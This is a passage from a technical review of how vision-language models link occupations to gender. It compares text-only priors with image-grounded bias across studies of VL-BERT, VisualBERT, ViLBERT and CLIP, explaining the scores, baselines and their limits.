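# Textual and visual bias in vision-language models: do language priors alone link occupations to demographic groups?

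## What a text prior is and how it can be told apart from evidence in the image

A vision-language model (VLM) takes both images and text as input, and people use it to caption photographs, search image collections and answer questions about pictures. Many of these models associate occupations with demographic groups. For example, given a picture of someone in scrubs, or only the word "nurse", a model may assign a higher probability to "woman" than to "man". The model may have learned the association from text, from images, or from both together. Researchers try to tell these apart by comparing a model's answers with and without an image. Most of the evidence concerns gender, which nearly all the studies treat as two categories, and most of it comes from open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and examine. Researchers have studied race, age and closed commercial models far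 less.

### How images reach a language model

A generative VLM, which writes its answers as text, usually has three parts. The vision encoder divides an image into small patches and turns each one into a vector, a long list of numbers. The connector converts those vectors into the format that the third part, a language model called the language backbone, uses for words. Developers usually train the backbone on text before they add any images. The backbone uses the converted patches and the words of the question together to compute a probability for every possible next word of the answer.

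Vision-language models differ in how they take in images and in the order of their training. *Believing Is Seeing* (Vankadaru and DuTell, 2026) compared eleven open models that take in images in eight different ways. LLaVA-1.5, which recurs throughout the research on bias, passes the output of its image encoder through a small neural network and inserts the result into the word sequence. Llama-3.2-Vision keeps the image out of the word sequence and connects it to the backbone through separate attention layers. Emu3 converts a picture into discrete symbols that share a vocabulary with text, and Fuyu has no vision encoder. *Vision Language Models are Biased* (Vo, Dang and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes late fusion, in which developers attach a vision encoder to a model trained only on text, from early fusion, in which the model learns from a mixture of text and images. An early-fusion model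 has no text-only stage, so researchers cannot test what its backbone had learned before it was trained on images.

Contrastive models such as CLIP instead have one encoder for images and one for text, and training pulls a picture and its matching caption towards the same place in a shared vector space. CLIP's output is a similarity score between a picture and a phrase. Konavoor, Dandekar and colleagues (2025) note in *Vision-Language Models display a strong gender bias* that such a space is useful for retrieval and for zero-shot transfer, which is applying the model to a new task without training examples. The two kinds of model overlap in practice, since LLaVA-1.5, a generative VLM, uses CLIP's vision encoder. CLIP learned from captioned pictures, so the "visual" half of LLaVA-1.5 has already been shaped partly by language.

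### Measuring an association with and without an image

A model associates an occupation with a group when naming or showing the occupation changes how probable the group is in its output. The text prior is the association the model expresses when it receives no image, wherever it learned that association. If developers updated the backbone while training on pictures, the finished VLM's text prior may come partly from those pictures. Image-grounded bias is a difference in the model's answer that appears only because of something in the image.

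For a generative model and the attribute of gender, the usual text-only association score is a log-odds:

text-only score = ln[P(female | occupation) / P(male | occupation)]

Zero means that the model gives both answers the same probability, a positive number means a lean towards "female", and a negative number a lean towards "male". Adding an image gives a second log-odds, and the difference between the two is the image shift:

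image shift = (log-odds with the image) − (log-odds without it)

In an invented example, a model given no image assigns a nurse a probability of 0.80 for "female" and 0.20 for "male". The log-odds of "female" are ln(0.80/0.20), or +1.39. Adding a picture of a faceless nurse lowers the probability of "female" to 0.40, and the log-odds become ln(0.40/0.60), or −0.41. The image shift is the difference, −1.79 (calculated before rounding). This means the odds of "female" fall from 4:1 to 2:3, a sixfold change.

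Log-odds suit this purpose better than percentages because equal steps multiply the odds by the same factor. A move from 0.50 to 0.59 is about the same size on this scale as one from 0.98 to 0.986, though the first is 9 percentage points and the second only 0.6. There is also some empirical support for adding the contributions together. Vankadaru and DuTell fitted a model in which image clarity and prior strength contribute separately to the log-odds that the answer matches the image, and they detected no interaction between the two.

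The score leaves out the probability the model puts on "person" or on a refusal, so a model that almost always declines to guess can still have a large score. An answer may span several tokens, the word fragments that a model produces one at a time, or have several acceptable wordings, so the researcher must decide how to combine their probabilities. Vankadaru and DuTell add up the log-probabilities of the tokens in each accepted wording and keep the highest total on each side of the comparison. Where a company's interface returns only finished answers, researchers have to count answers over repeated trials, and if every answer is "male", the log-odds are not finite. For contrastive models, and for the internal vectors of generative ones, researchers use a difference in similarity instead of log-odds, and this difference does not convert into probabilities.

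### Why "which gender?" and "which job?" can disagree

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for reversing a conditional probability, splits the text-only score into two parts:

ln[P(female | occupation) / P(male | occupation)] = ln[P(occupation | female) / P(occupation | male)] + ln[P(female) / P(male)]

The first term on the right is specific to the occupation and measures how much more probable the job is for a woman than for a man. The second term does not include the job and is the model's general default. When it is negative, the model has a general male default, meaning it tends to answer "male" for any person.

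In the same invented example, suppose the model gives "female" a probability of only 0.30 when no job is given. The general default is then ln(0.30/0.70), or −0.85. Since the total for "nurse" is +1.39, the occupation-specific part must be +2.23, which makes the job about nine times as probable for a woman as for a man. "Florist" might have an occupation-specific part of +0.60. The model then links florists with women, but the total is −0.25, so it still answers "male" to "male or female?"

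A study that measures which gender a model assigns to each job would count this florist as male bias. A study that compares the jobs a model assigns to a woman and to a man would link the florist with women, because the general default cancels out in that comparison. Both results are valid, since the studies measure different terms of the same equation, but a strong general default can make them point in opposite directions for many occupations at once.

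Many studies of the second type use a forced-choice prompt, a question that makes the model pick one of the given groups or occupations, such as "Is she a nurse or a doctor?" The answer for a single picture depends partly on the model's estimate of how common nurses and doctors are. Researchers can cancel this influence only by asking the same question about a man and comparing the answers. They can make this comparison with counterfactual images, which differ in the person's apparent gender but are otherwise as alike as possible.

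Both forms appear in the literature. Srinivasan and Bisk (2021), in *Worst of Both Worlds*, asked models to fill in a missing object in captions such as "The man is carrying a …", and computed the logarithm of the ratio P(object | female) / P(object | male). If a job replaces the object, this log ratio is the occupation-specific part. Marin-Llobet, Henniger and Banaji (2026), in *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input*, asked "If you had to guess, is this person male or female?" and repeated the question without an image to obtain a text-only prior. Because the question names no occupation, the model has no information about the job without the image, and the text-only run can reveal only the general default.

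Real models may not follow this split exactly. Bayes' rule holds only for probabilities that are consistent with each other, and a language model may give inconsistent probabilities when the wording of a question changes. A researcher who measures the three terms with three prompts may find that they do not satisfy the rule.

### Recognising the job can bring in the text prior

Bias that appears only when a model receives an image can still come from text. For example, a model might be given a picture of a hospital ward with a faceless figure in scrubs, and a question that says only "this person". The model may recognise the job from the bed and the uniform, then apply the same association it would apply to the word "nurse". The answer "female" depends on the image, because it would change if the image showed a building site, but the link between nursing and women could still come entirely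 from text. Alternatively, the model may give the same answer because of something about the figure itself, such as pink clothing.

Research on counting and captioning shows that prior expectations can strongly influence a model's answers even when it has an image. Vo and colleagues edited pictures of familiar things, giving a bird a third leg or an Adidas logo a fourth stripe, and put counting questions to five commercial models. The models answered every question about the unedited pictures correctly. On the altered ones they averaged 17.05%, and 75.70% of their answers matched the usual fact about the subject. Newer models do better but still show the pattern. In *CounterCount*, Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues (2026) found that average accuracy across 16 models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, fell from 91.6% on ordinary images to 49.5% on altered ones, where people scored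 97.5%. The effect also varies by subject. In *Seeing What Is Actually There* (2026), GPT-5 gave the answer that fitted prior knowledge on 84.5% of altered counting images but on only 14.5% of industrial ones. In *When Words Speak Louder Than Images*, Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured the prior directly by having five open models fill a blank in a caption without the image. The more a model favoured its text-only guess over the correct word, the less often it completed the caption correctly once it had the image, although larger models were less influenced by the prior. Models still often follow the image when it conflicts with expectation. In Vankadaru and DuTell's main set of such conflicts, the eleven models gave answers that matched the picture 64% to 82% of the time.

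Of these results, the one from Fang and colleagues bears most directly on text priors, because they measured it without showing the model any images. A model could learn from photographs as easily as from books that birds have two legs. However, Vo and colleagues found that printing the subject's name on the altered picture lowered accuracy by a further 2 to 6 points, which is some evidence for a text prior.

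The counting studies also tested what triggers the stored answer. Alzahrani and colleagues replaced the subject's name in the question with a general word, such as "animal" for "parrot", and accuracy hardly changed. When they blurred everything in the picture except the parts to count, the share of answers that matched the usual number fell by 4.8 points. When Vo and colleagues removed the background, accuracy rose by 21.09 points. So recognizing the subject in the picture is enough to trigger the stored answer. This identifies the trigger but not where the model learned the fact, since a picture of a parrot can trigger a fact that the backbone learned from text. The test therefore does not establish Alzahrani and colleagues' conclusion that the knowledge itself must originate on the vision side.

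The same ambiguity affects attempts to locate gender bias inside a model. *Mechanism-Level Evaluation for Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that in InstructBLIP, an open VLM, the vision layers contributed almost nothing to the measured bias when the question named the occupation but were the main contributor when it did not. The vision layers may hold a bias that naming the occupation suppresses. Another possibility is that when the question doesn't name the occupation, information about it can reach the backbone only through the vision layers. In that case, their contribution would be large even if every association between occupations and gender were in the backbone.

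A researcher can reduce the problem by naming the job in the question both with and without the image, so that recognizing the job from the image adds little. For a consistent reasoner, the image shift then equals ln[P(image | female, job) / P(image | male, job)], the evidence about gender that the picture provides beyond the job. If the picture really hid gender, the shift would be zero. The invented shift of −1.79 would then need an explanation, such as a leftover cue or a male default that grows stronger when an image is present.

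A shift is harder to interpret if the question says only "this person". Suppose the model in the example fails to recognise the nurse at all. Its answer then falls back on the general default of −0.85, and the shift is −2.23. This is larger than before, even though the picture contains no evidence about gender and there is no image-grounded bias.

### What to compare the image with

The size of an image shift depends on what counts as having no image. Researchers use four baselines, and each leaves something uncontrolled.

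| Baseline | What the researcher supplies | What remains uncontrolled |
|---|---|---|
| Backbone alone | The question, to the language model from before image training | Changes that image training made to the backbone |
| VLM with no image | The question, to the finished VLM | Refusals, and wording that presupposes a picture |
| Blank image | The question with a black or grey rectangle | Effects of receiving any image at all |
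| Ambiguous image | The question with a picture that shows the job and hides the attribute | Leftover cues, and failure to recognise the job |

Testing a VLM's language backbone alone comes closest to measuring what the model learned from text. Srinivasan and Bisk compared BERT, a text-only model, with VL-BERT, a related model trained on captioned images, and withheld the image from VL-BERT for part of the comparison. This isolates how image training changed the associations between words, which testing only the finished VLM cannot do. Testing an unrelated language model is a weaker substitute. *Ill-Posed by Design* (2026), a study of how VLMs use visual evidence, put its questions to ChatGPT 5.5 without images as an outside reference. This indicates how much a strong language model can extract from the question, but it is weak evidence about the backbone of any particular VLM.

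Withholding the image from the finished VLM best matches the definition of the text prior, but this does not work with some models. In *Ill-Posed by Design*, Molmo-7B-D returned empty answers to every text-only query, so it was given a grey rectangle instead. *HumanVQA* (2026), which compares models with human viewers, had to do the same for six contrastive models and two generative ones. *Seeing without Looking* (2026) used a black rectangle for every model to keep the comparison uniform. Results labelled "no image" can therefore include both runs without an image and runs with a blank one.

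The wording of the prompt also matters. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked commercial models about pictures without supplying any, and on average the models confidently described the missing picture more than 60% of the time. The team then tested GPT-5.1 with and without telling it that the image was missing and that it should guess. The model scored lower on all three benchmarks when told to guess. On one benchmark, it did worse in 23 of 30 subject categories and better in five. A text prior measured with "Is this person male or female?" may therefore differ from one measured with "There is no picture; please guess", so a study should report which wording it used.

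A blank image keeps the input format constant, but the model may not treat it as a missing image. *Visual Grounding in Zero-Shot Vision-Language Control* (2026) tested this on driving decisions. Replacing the road image with a grey rectangle left the small model SmolVLM's output unchanged on 90% of frames, whereas removing the image changed it on 90%. The much larger Qwen2.5-VL-72B kept its original decision on 39.6% of frames in both cases. A blank image also doesn't reliably make a model decline to answer. In *Detect Before You Leap*, Miah, Haque and colleagues (2026) built a test set in which three quarters of the images were black or unrelated to the question. Under an ordinary prompt, the 14 models answered when they should have declined on 57.3% to 75.0% of the whole set, and a model that never declines would score 75.0%.

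*From Individuals to Interactions* (Xu and Wang, 2025) provides the clearest evidence on gender. Six VLMs wrote stories about a man and a woman, and another language model judged which character had the higher status. With a blank image, all six models favoured the man. With no image, four of them favoured the woman, as they did with the full picture. Janus-Pro-7B's status score, where positive values favour men, was −10.0 without an image and +19.5 with a blank one. Testing only with a blank image would therefore have given the wrong direction for the text prior in four of the six models.

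An ambiguous image avoids the strangeness of a blank one and resembles cases that occur in use, such as a worker in full protective gear. Its weakness is that its ambiguity rests only on the judgement of the people who check it. Marin-Llobet and colleagues generated pictures of faceless workers and had a human annotator discard any with visible gender markers. When they then changed the colour of a single garment, one model's internal gender associations shifted substantially. Posture, build and patterns introduced by the image generator could provide similar cues.

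No single baseline is enough to show where a bias comes from. The most informative designs name the job in every condition, use the fully trained VLM without an image as the reference, and add a blank image to see how much of the shift comes from simply having an image.

### Sufficiency, prediction and cause

The claim that "language priors explain the bias" can mean three things, and they need different evidence.

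The claim that language priors "alone" link occupations to demographic groups can mean that the text prior is sufficient to produce the association. A reliable text-only score shows whether this is true. Xu and Wang found gendered patterns in all six models without any image, so text was sufficient for their storytelling task. Their result doesn't show whether images would add to those patterns, reverse them or have no effect.

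It can mean that the text prior predicts the answers a model gives when images are present. A researcher can test this by computing the text-only score for many occupations and checking whether the answers with images follow the same order. A strong correlation would be useful, since text-only tests are easy to run, but it would not show that the text prior produces the answers. Written text and photographs record the same societies, so a model could learn from each separately that nurses are mostly women, and the two sets of scores would then agree without either influencing the other. The text prior may also predict the answers only weakly. In Vankadaru and DuTell's experiments, a stronger prior made nearly every model less likely to give the answer supported by the image, yet prior strength and image clarity together accounted for only 3% to 10% of the variation between items (measured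 as deviance on items held out from the fit).

The strongest meaning is causal and concerns how much of the bias would disappear if the text prior changed while the image stayed the same. Testing this requires an intervention. Vankadaru and DuTell added a few words before the statement to strengthen or weaken the prior, and the decisions of three LLaVA-type models moved in the expected direction. Fang and colleagues reworded captions to evoke a weaker prior while keeping their meaning, and sometimes the answer changed. They present these results as proof that such cases exist and do not estimate how common they are. Both experiments concern objects and scenes, so they make a causal role for text priors in occupational bias plausible without measuring it. Causal mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through a chosen part of the model, comes closer to measuring that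 role, but the part that carries an association may not be where the association began.

Even a well-designed intervention may not give a meaningful percentage for how much of a result comes from the text prior. In the invented example, the text prior contributes +1.39 and the image −1.79, for a total of −0.41. Dividing +1.39 by −0.41 attributes about −340% of the result to the text prior. A percentage makes sense only when text and image shift the result in the same direction. Even then, there is no unique way to divide the result between them if each strengthens the other's effect.

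### Labour statistics as a yardstick

A score of zero would mean that the model treats a job as evenly divided between women and men, which few jobs are. Many studies therefore compare a model's answers with labour statistics. Marin-Llobet and colleagues use the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, whose averages for 2025 put women at 4.7% of construction workers, 49.4% of scientists, 87.3% of nurses and 97.1% of preschool teachers. These shares can be converted to the scale of the text-only score, where the figure for nurses is +1.93. The invented model scores +1.39 without an image, so it links nursing with women less strongly than the US workforce would justify. With the faceless picture it scores −0.41, which means it links nursing with men instead.

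US employment figures help to show whether a model exaggerates, reproduces or reverses a real imbalance. They also help in judging its general default. Women hold a little under half of US jobs, so the log-odds that a worker is a woman are only slightly below zero, and a default of −0.85 would not match the figures. But the share of women in a job is the right comparison only when the model is asked "which gender?" When it is asked "which job?", the 
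comparison should use the proportion of women who do the job relative to the proportion of men who do it. National figures also describe one country in one year, while a model's training data mix countries and decades.

Matching the statistics does not show that a model's answer about an individual is fair. Suppose a model is shown faceless nurses who are 87.3% women, as in the US workforce, and answers "female" for a random 87.3% of them. Its answers match the workforce share exactly, but about 22% of them are wrong. It calls a male nurse a woman in 87.3% of cases and a female nurse a man in only 12.7%. Always answering "female" would cut the errors to 12.7%, but all of them would be about men. Both policies are accurate about the occupation but unreliable about the people in it who are not typical. If the picture holds no evidence of gender, the model could also say so, unless the prompt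 forces a choice. Whether a guess from group averages is acceptable depends on its use. It may do little harm in an estimate of how many women appear in a photo archive, and a good deal in software that screens job applicants.

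## BERT and VL-BERT: the first comparisons with and without images

The first comparisons of this kind used BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018 and had trained to predict hidden words in ordinary sentences. In August 2019 several teams adapted it to take in pictures too. Su, Zhu and colleagues (2019), in *VL-BERT*, copied BERT's trained parameters into a new model and added vectors for the parts of a picture that an object detector had marked. They trained it on about 3.3 million captioned images from the web, mixed in equal parts with text from books and English Wikipedia. VL-BERT still predicted hidden words, but it could also use the picture. For example, the picture shows whether the missing word in "kitten drinking from …" is "bowl" or "bottle".

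VL-BERT was therefore built from a known text-only model, BERT. It is also easier to test without images than many later VLMs, because half of its training examples were text alone. A short caption without an image was still a somewhat unusual input, since every caption in its training data was paired with an image.

### A score from hidden words

Researchers applied to VL-BERT a score that was first developed for text. In *Measuring Bias in Contextualized Word Representations*, Kurita, Vyas and colleagues (2019) gave BERT the sentence "… is a programmer" and recorded the probability of "he" in the gap. They divided this by the probability of "he" in "… is a …", with the job also hidden. They then took the logarithm and subtracted the same quantity for "she". The division removes BERT's general preference for one pronoun over the other, leaving the part of the score that is specific to the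 occupation.

Kurita and colleagues applied the method to the job titles in the 1,000 best-paid entries of a Maryland county's salary records. BERT linked 88.5% of the titles more strongly with "he" than with "she". This is direct evidence of a text prior for occupations, but its size is hard to interpret because BERT also linked 80.0% of positive personality traits and 78.9% of negative ones more strongly with "he". Part of the lean towards men is therefore probably unrelated to jobs.

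### Three sources of bias in VL-BERT

Srinivasan and Bisk extended this method to VL-BERT in 2021, using captions with a hidden object, such as "The man is drinking …". Their general score is:

S(E, g) = ln[P(E | g) / P(E | neutral)]

Here E is the object (the "entity") and g is the gender. If "beer" has a probability of 0.10 with "man" in the caption and 0.05 with "person", the score is ln 2, or +0.69. Srinivasan and Bisk computed three versions of the score, one for each place where bias might enter.

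| Source of bias | Held fixed | Varied | Score for "man" and "beer" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image-text pretraining | The caption "The man is drinking …", with no image | The model | ln[P(beer) in VL-BERT / P(beer) in BERT] |
| Language context | VL-BERT, and a picture that includes beer | The word "man" or "person" in the caption | ln[P(beer) with "man" / P(beer) with "person"] |
| Visual context | VL-BERT, and the caption "The person is drinking …" | A picture of a man with beer, or no picture | ln[P(beer) with the picture / P(beer) without it] |

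The pretraining version differs from the general formula because its denominator is BERT's probability for the same gendered caption rather than a neutral term. It is also the only one of the three versions that uses no images.

Subtracting the male score from the female score gives a bias score for each object, B(E) = S(E, female) − S(E, male), which is positive when the object is more strongly associated with women. In both the language and visual versions, the neutral term is the same for both genders, so it cancels. The visual bias score therefore compares photographs of women with photographs of men and does not depend on the run without an image.

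### Purses, briefcases and 40 other objects

Srinivasan and Bisk first tried the scores on six objects in three pairs: purse and briefcase, apron and suit, wine and beer. For each object they collected 12 photographs, six with a man and six with a woman.

In the language test, "purse" became much more probable with "woman" in the caption than with "person", and much less probable with "man", although the photographs showed a purse every time. Gender also made a considerable difference for briefcase, apron and beer, but little for suit and wine. The visual test divided the objects in the same way. With "person" in the caption, VL-BERT was more confident of "purse" and "apron" when the photograph showed a woman, and of "briefcase" and "beer" when it showed a man.

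The visual result is weaker evidence than the language result because the photographs of men and women were not counterfactual images. If the purses were larger or clearer in the six pictures of women, the visual score would lean towards women even if gender had no effect. The language test avoids this problem because it changes one word and keeps the picture the same.

For one photograph of a man with a purse, VL-BERT gave "purse" a probability of 0.0018 and "briefcase" 0.4944, about 275 times as much. For another photograph, in which the object was a briefcase, it gave the two words similar probabilities, 0.084 for "purse" and 0.067 for "briefcase". Srinivasan and Bisk conclude that gender bias overrode the visual evidence in both cases.

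The caption in the visual test refers only to a "person", however, so VL-BERT could get the man's gender only from the photograph. If the stereotype explains the error, the visual evidence of the man's gender outweighed the visual evidence of the purse. In that case, the link between men and briefcases may still have come from text, but the photograph triggered it. Alternatively, VL-BERT may simply have mistaken one bag for another. A photograph of a woman holding the same purse in the same way would help distinguish these explanations.

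The pretraining comparison measured how the text prior changed between BERT and VL-BERT. "Briefcase" became more probable for both genders, but the increase was much larger for men. "Apron", "wine" and "beer" became less probable for both, and the fall was larger for women. "Purse" became more probable for men and less probable for women, so all five objects moved towards men.

Srinivasan and Bisk then repeated the text-only part with a longer list of objects. They asked ten people about 50 objects and kept the 40 for which a majority agreed on a masculine or feminine stereotype. Without an image, VL-BERT's scores matched the stereotype for most of the 40. Most of the scores had also shifted towards men relative to BERT's.

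A move towards men strengthens the stereotype for briefcases but weakens it for purses. VL-BERT still linked cats with women and cigars with men, but less strongly than BERT did. The move towards men is different from a general male default, which cancels out in this kind of score.

The comparison also does not show that images caused the change in associations. VL-BERT's additional training included millions of new captions along with the pictures, and web captions may describe men and women differently from books and encyclopedias, so the captions alone could have changed the associations. Isolating the effect of images would require comparing VL-BERT with a version of BERT trained on the same captions without the pictures, but Srinivasan and Bisk compared it only with the original BERT.

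Their evidence on occupations is also indirect. The case study includes no jobs, but they chose suits and briefcases partly because people associate business with men. *Survey of Social Bias in Vision-Language Models* (2023) describes a later test in which occupations filled the gap in captions such as "The woman is …".

### The word-embedding association test

Ross, Katz and Barbu (2021) did include occupations in *Measuring Social Biases in Grounded Vision and Language Embeddings*. They measured the similarity of internal vectors instead of output probabilities. They released the first version of their paper in February 2020, more than a year before Srinivasan and Bisk's.

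Their method builds on the word-embedding association test (WEAT), a test for text introduced in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases* (Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan, 2016). An embedding is the vector a model uses to represent a word. Using embeddings trained only on web text, Caliskan and colleagues reproduced a range of biases that psychologists had found in people by using the Implicit Association Test, which infers associations from reaction times.

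WEAT needs two sets of target words, such as words for men and words for women, and two sets of attribute words, A and B. For occupations, A might contain engineering jobs and B caring jobs. The calculation has three steps:

s(t) = (average similarity of word t to A) − (average similarity of word t to B)

S = (average s for the male words) − (average s for the female words)

d = S / (standard deviation of s across all the male and female words)

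Similarity here is the cosine of the angle between two vectors. The cosine is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. S is the test statistic and d is the effect size. In an invented example, s is 0.10 for "he", 0.08 for "man", −0.06 for "she" and −0.04 for "woman". S is 0.09 − (−0.05), or 0.14. The standard deviation of the four values is 0.071, so d is 1.98. The largest possible d is 2 when the two sets of target words are the same size.

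To test for significance, researchers shuffle the target words between the two sets many times and count how often S is larger than with the real sets. A large d does not guarantee significance. The four words in the example can be divided into two pairs in only six ways, so the real division would give the highest S one time in six by chance.

Because d divides by the spread of the scores, it measures how cleanly the male and female words separate, not how strong the associations are. If every score in the example were half as large, S would fall to 0.07, but d would still be 1.98.

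### Occupations with images

Ross and colleagues computed the same quantities from the vectors a model produces when given an image as well as words. They collected 10,228 images from Google Images and two captioned-image datasets, COCO and Conceptual Captions. They tested VisualBERT and ViLBERT, two other models from 2019 that build on BERT.

Their first experiment measured the bias averaged over images. In the second, the picture matched the gender word, so a word for women came with a picture of a woman, even for a job that people associate with men. If visual evidence against a stereotype reduces the bias, d should be lower in the second experiment. These are the effect sizes that Ross and colleagues obtained for gender and occupation with pictures from Google Images:

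| Model | Vector compared | Averaged over images | Image matches the gender word |
|---|---|---|---|
| VisualBERT | Single word | 0.91 | 0.79 |
| VisualBERT | Whole sentence | 0.98 | 1.07 |
| VisualBERT | Word within a sentence | 1.12 | 1.14 |
| ViLBERT | Single word | 1.80 | 1.77 |
| ViLBERT | Whole sentence | 1.82 | 1.81 |
| ViLBERT | Word within a sentence | 1.55 | 1.64 |

Three of the six values fell and three rose. VisualBERT's average stayed at 1.00, and ViLBERT's went from 1.72 to 1.74. The matching pictures therefore barely changed the separation between male and female words. They may still have weakened the associations, because d would not change if every association shrank by the same proportion, though the unstandardised statistic S would.

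A third experiment kept the words fixed and varied only the images, to measure how much of the bias came from vision. With Google Images, the effect for occupations was near zero, but with pictures from Conceptual Captions, ViLBERT's effect sizes were 1.89, 1.80 and 1.94, close to the maximum. *Survey of Social Bias in Vision-Language Models* summarises the work as showing that language dominates the bias, which fits the Google Images result but not the Conceptual Captions one. In the original paper, the caption of one results table contradicts the main text on the role of vision.

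*ViLBERT* (2019) reports that the model trained on one of the two image sets, Conceptual Captions, so it may already have learned to connect those pictures with the gendered words in their captions. Vision could then have a large effect on familiar pictures and very little on new ones. *Gender Bias in Vision-Language In-Context Learning* (2026) also found that the gender bias of current VLMs varied across datasets and tasks, and warns against diagnosing a model from only one dataset or task.

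It is also unclear whether WEAT works for models such as BERT, where a word's vector changes with the sentence around it. Kurita and colleagues ran five comparisons on BERT and found significant bias in all five with their hidden-word score but in none with WEAT. *On Measuring Social Biases in Sentence Encoders* (2019) extended WEAT from words to sentences, also got erratic results, and suggested that cosine similarity may be a poor measure for these models. *A Multilingual Perspective on Probing Gender Bias* (2024), by contrast, cites a proof that WEAT systematically overestimates bias.

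These doubts matter most for Ross and colleagues' conclusion that embeddings from models with images are at least as biased as embeddings from text alone. They compared their results with earlier ones for sentence encoders, and a test that can miss bias in BERT may make the text-only models look less biased than they are. Their comparison also lacks the main advantage of Srinivasan and Bisk's design, which compared VL-BERT with the model it started from.

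VisualBERT and ViLBERT also differ greatly from today's generative VLMs. *Revealing and Reducing Gender Biases in Vision and Language Assistants (VLAs)* (2024) examined 22 open generative VLMs and found that they reproduced real-world gender imbalances between occupations.

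## CLIP: occupation phrases, faces and training captions

VL-BERT started from BERT, a text-only model, so Srinivasan and Bisk could measure what BERT had learned before training on pictures. OpenAI instead trained CLIP's text encoder from scratch alongside its image encoder, on about 400 million captioned images from the web. A researcher can still give the text encoder a phrase without a picture, but the resulting score does not measure what a model learns from text alone, because pictures helped shape every vector the encoder produces.

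Zhang, Guo and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Joint Vision-Language Social Bias Removal for CLIP*, write the probability that CLIP matches caption j with picture k in a training batch as:

P(picture k | caption j) = exp(tⱼ · vₖ / τ) / Σₘ exp(tⱼ · vₘ / τ)

Here t and v are the vectors for a caption and a picture, t · v is their similarity, and the sum runs over all the pictures in the batch. The learned number τ sets how strongly a difference in similarity affects the probability. With τ at 0.01, a picture that is 0.02 more similar to the caption than another is about 7.4 times as probable. Training raises the probability of the correct picture for each caption and the correct caption for each picture.

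Suppose thousands of captions contain "nurse" without mentioning gender, and most of their pictures show women. Training then moves the vectors for both "nurse" and "woman" towards pictures of women, so the two words can end up close together even if no caption contains both.

### Text to text, image to text, image to image

Researchers can compute three kinds of similarity in CLIP's shared space, and training on pairs can affect all of them.

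| Similarity | Example | What can influence it besides the items compared |
|---|---|---|
| Text to text | "nurse" and "female nurse" | The pictures that came with such captions |
| Image to text | A photograph of a woman and "nurse" | Any default that makes one group's photographs fit most phrases better |
| Image to image | A portrait of a woman and a picture of a hospital ward | The captions that came with such pictures |

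A gap between these scores shows where an association appears in the trained model. If "nurse" were closer to "female nurse" than to "male nurse" but equally close to photographs of women and men, the association would exist among CLIP's phrases but would not affect how CLIP matches them to faces. If only the photographs produced a difference, the cause could be an association on the image side or a quirk of those photographs. Neither pattern would show whether CLIP learned the association from words or pictures.

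*Bias Begets Bias* (Kuchlous, Li and Wang, 2024) compared text-to-text and image-to-text scores for occupations. In the text test, "firefighter" had a cosine similarity of 0.971 with "male firefighter" and 0.919 with "female firefighter", a difference of +0.052. The difference for "nurse" was −0.022. Nine of the 12 occupations were closer to the male version, including "teacher" (+0.015) and "librarian" (+0.011). The average was +0.018, so "teacher" and "librarian" lean slightly female relative to the average. Part of the male lean may reflect a general male default, which the same test with "person" would have measured.

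For the image test, Kuchlous and colleagues collected photographs of male and female doctors and nurses. For both words, they compared similarity to all the photographs of men with similarity to all the photographs of women. "Doctor" scored 0.020 higher with the men and "nurse" 0.061 higher with the women, the same directions as in the text test. The sizes of the differences are not comparable between the two tests, because similarities between two phrases and between a phrase and a photograph are at different levels. Two occupations are also too few to show how well text-to-text scores predict image-to-text ones.

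Tests of other concepts showed clearer disagreements between CLIP's text and image vectors. Zhang and colleagues ran association tests like WEAT on each set separately. The image vectors linked men with careers and women with family. A test of science against the liberal arts gave a large, significant effect in the text vectors but a small, non-significant effect with the opposite sign in the image vectors. By the paper's sign convention, the text vectors linked science with women, contrary to the usual stereotype.

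Ghate, Slaughter and colleagues (2025) ran 26 such tests on 131 CLIP models in *Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance*. The tests measured how strongly the models linked groups with pleasantness, not with occupations. The models linked younger people with pleasantness when all the items were text, but older people when all the items were images. The researchers suggest that the names used for older people in the text tests are rare in the training data. If so, a gap between text and image results can come from the words and photographs a researcher chooses, even when the two encoders hold the same association.

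### Matching occupation phrases to faces

Konavoor and colleagues compared phrases about work with 220 cropped photographs of faces, 110 of men and 110 of women. They give two counts for the phrases: 150 in the text, and 320 in a table that lists 200 occupations and 120 activities. They put each phrase into several neutral sentences, such as "A person performing …", averaged the resulting vectors, and computed:

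score = (mean cosine similarity to the male faces) − (mean cosine similarity to the female faces)

A positive score here means a lean towards men. To estimate the uncertainty of each phrase's score, they used bootstrapping. They resampled each gender's faces with replacement 1,000 times, recomputed the score each time, and took the middle 95% of the results as the interval. To see how large the scores would be by chance, they also pooled the faces, split them at random into two groups and repeated the calculation.

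In all four versions of CLIP tested, the average size of the real scores was between 1.84 and 2.00 times that of the random ones. ViT-B/32 linked men most strongly with jobs such as firefighter, carpenter and truck driver, and women with nurse, teacher and caregiver. ViT-L/14 linked men most strongly with jobs such as pilot, chief executive and engineer, and women with therapist, counsellor and librarian. The face pictures showed no uniforms or workplaces, so CLIP did not need to recognise a job from the picture to produce these differences.

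The random split rules out chance, but it does not isolate the effect of occupation. If photographs of men matched every phrase slightly better, the ratio would still exceed 1. Subtracting the score for a neutral phrase such as "a person" would remove this effect. The study also has no text-to-text comparison, so it cannot show whether text alone links the same jobs to the same groups.

The averages for whole categories of work are unreliable, so the lists of occupations with the most extreme scores are better evidence. Domestic labour averages +1.180, which would mean a strong link with men, and technical labour averages −0.898, which would mean a strong link with women. Both contradict the lists. Five of the six category averages also fall outside their own 95% intervals, and the interval for domestic labour has a lower limit above its upper limit.

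In *Locating Demographic Bias at the Attention-Head Level in CLIP's Vision Encoder*, Yasser, Phunjanna and colleagues (2026) kept the job labels fixed and compared photographs of people at work. They had a version of CLIP choose a profession for each of 25,416 photographs, which showed people in 42 professions. It labelled 78.2% of female doctors as nurses and 13.4% as doctors, compared with 39.4% and 37.2% of male doctors. The odds of "nurse" over "doctor" were therefore about 5.8 to 1 for women and almost even for men. The ratio between these odds, 5.5, does not depend on the model's general preference for the label "nurse".

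Gender differences were statistically significant in 19 of the 42 professions, and age differences in seven. The images were ordinary photographs, not counterfactual images, so differences in clothing, equipment or setting could have influenced the labels.

### From similarity scores to search results

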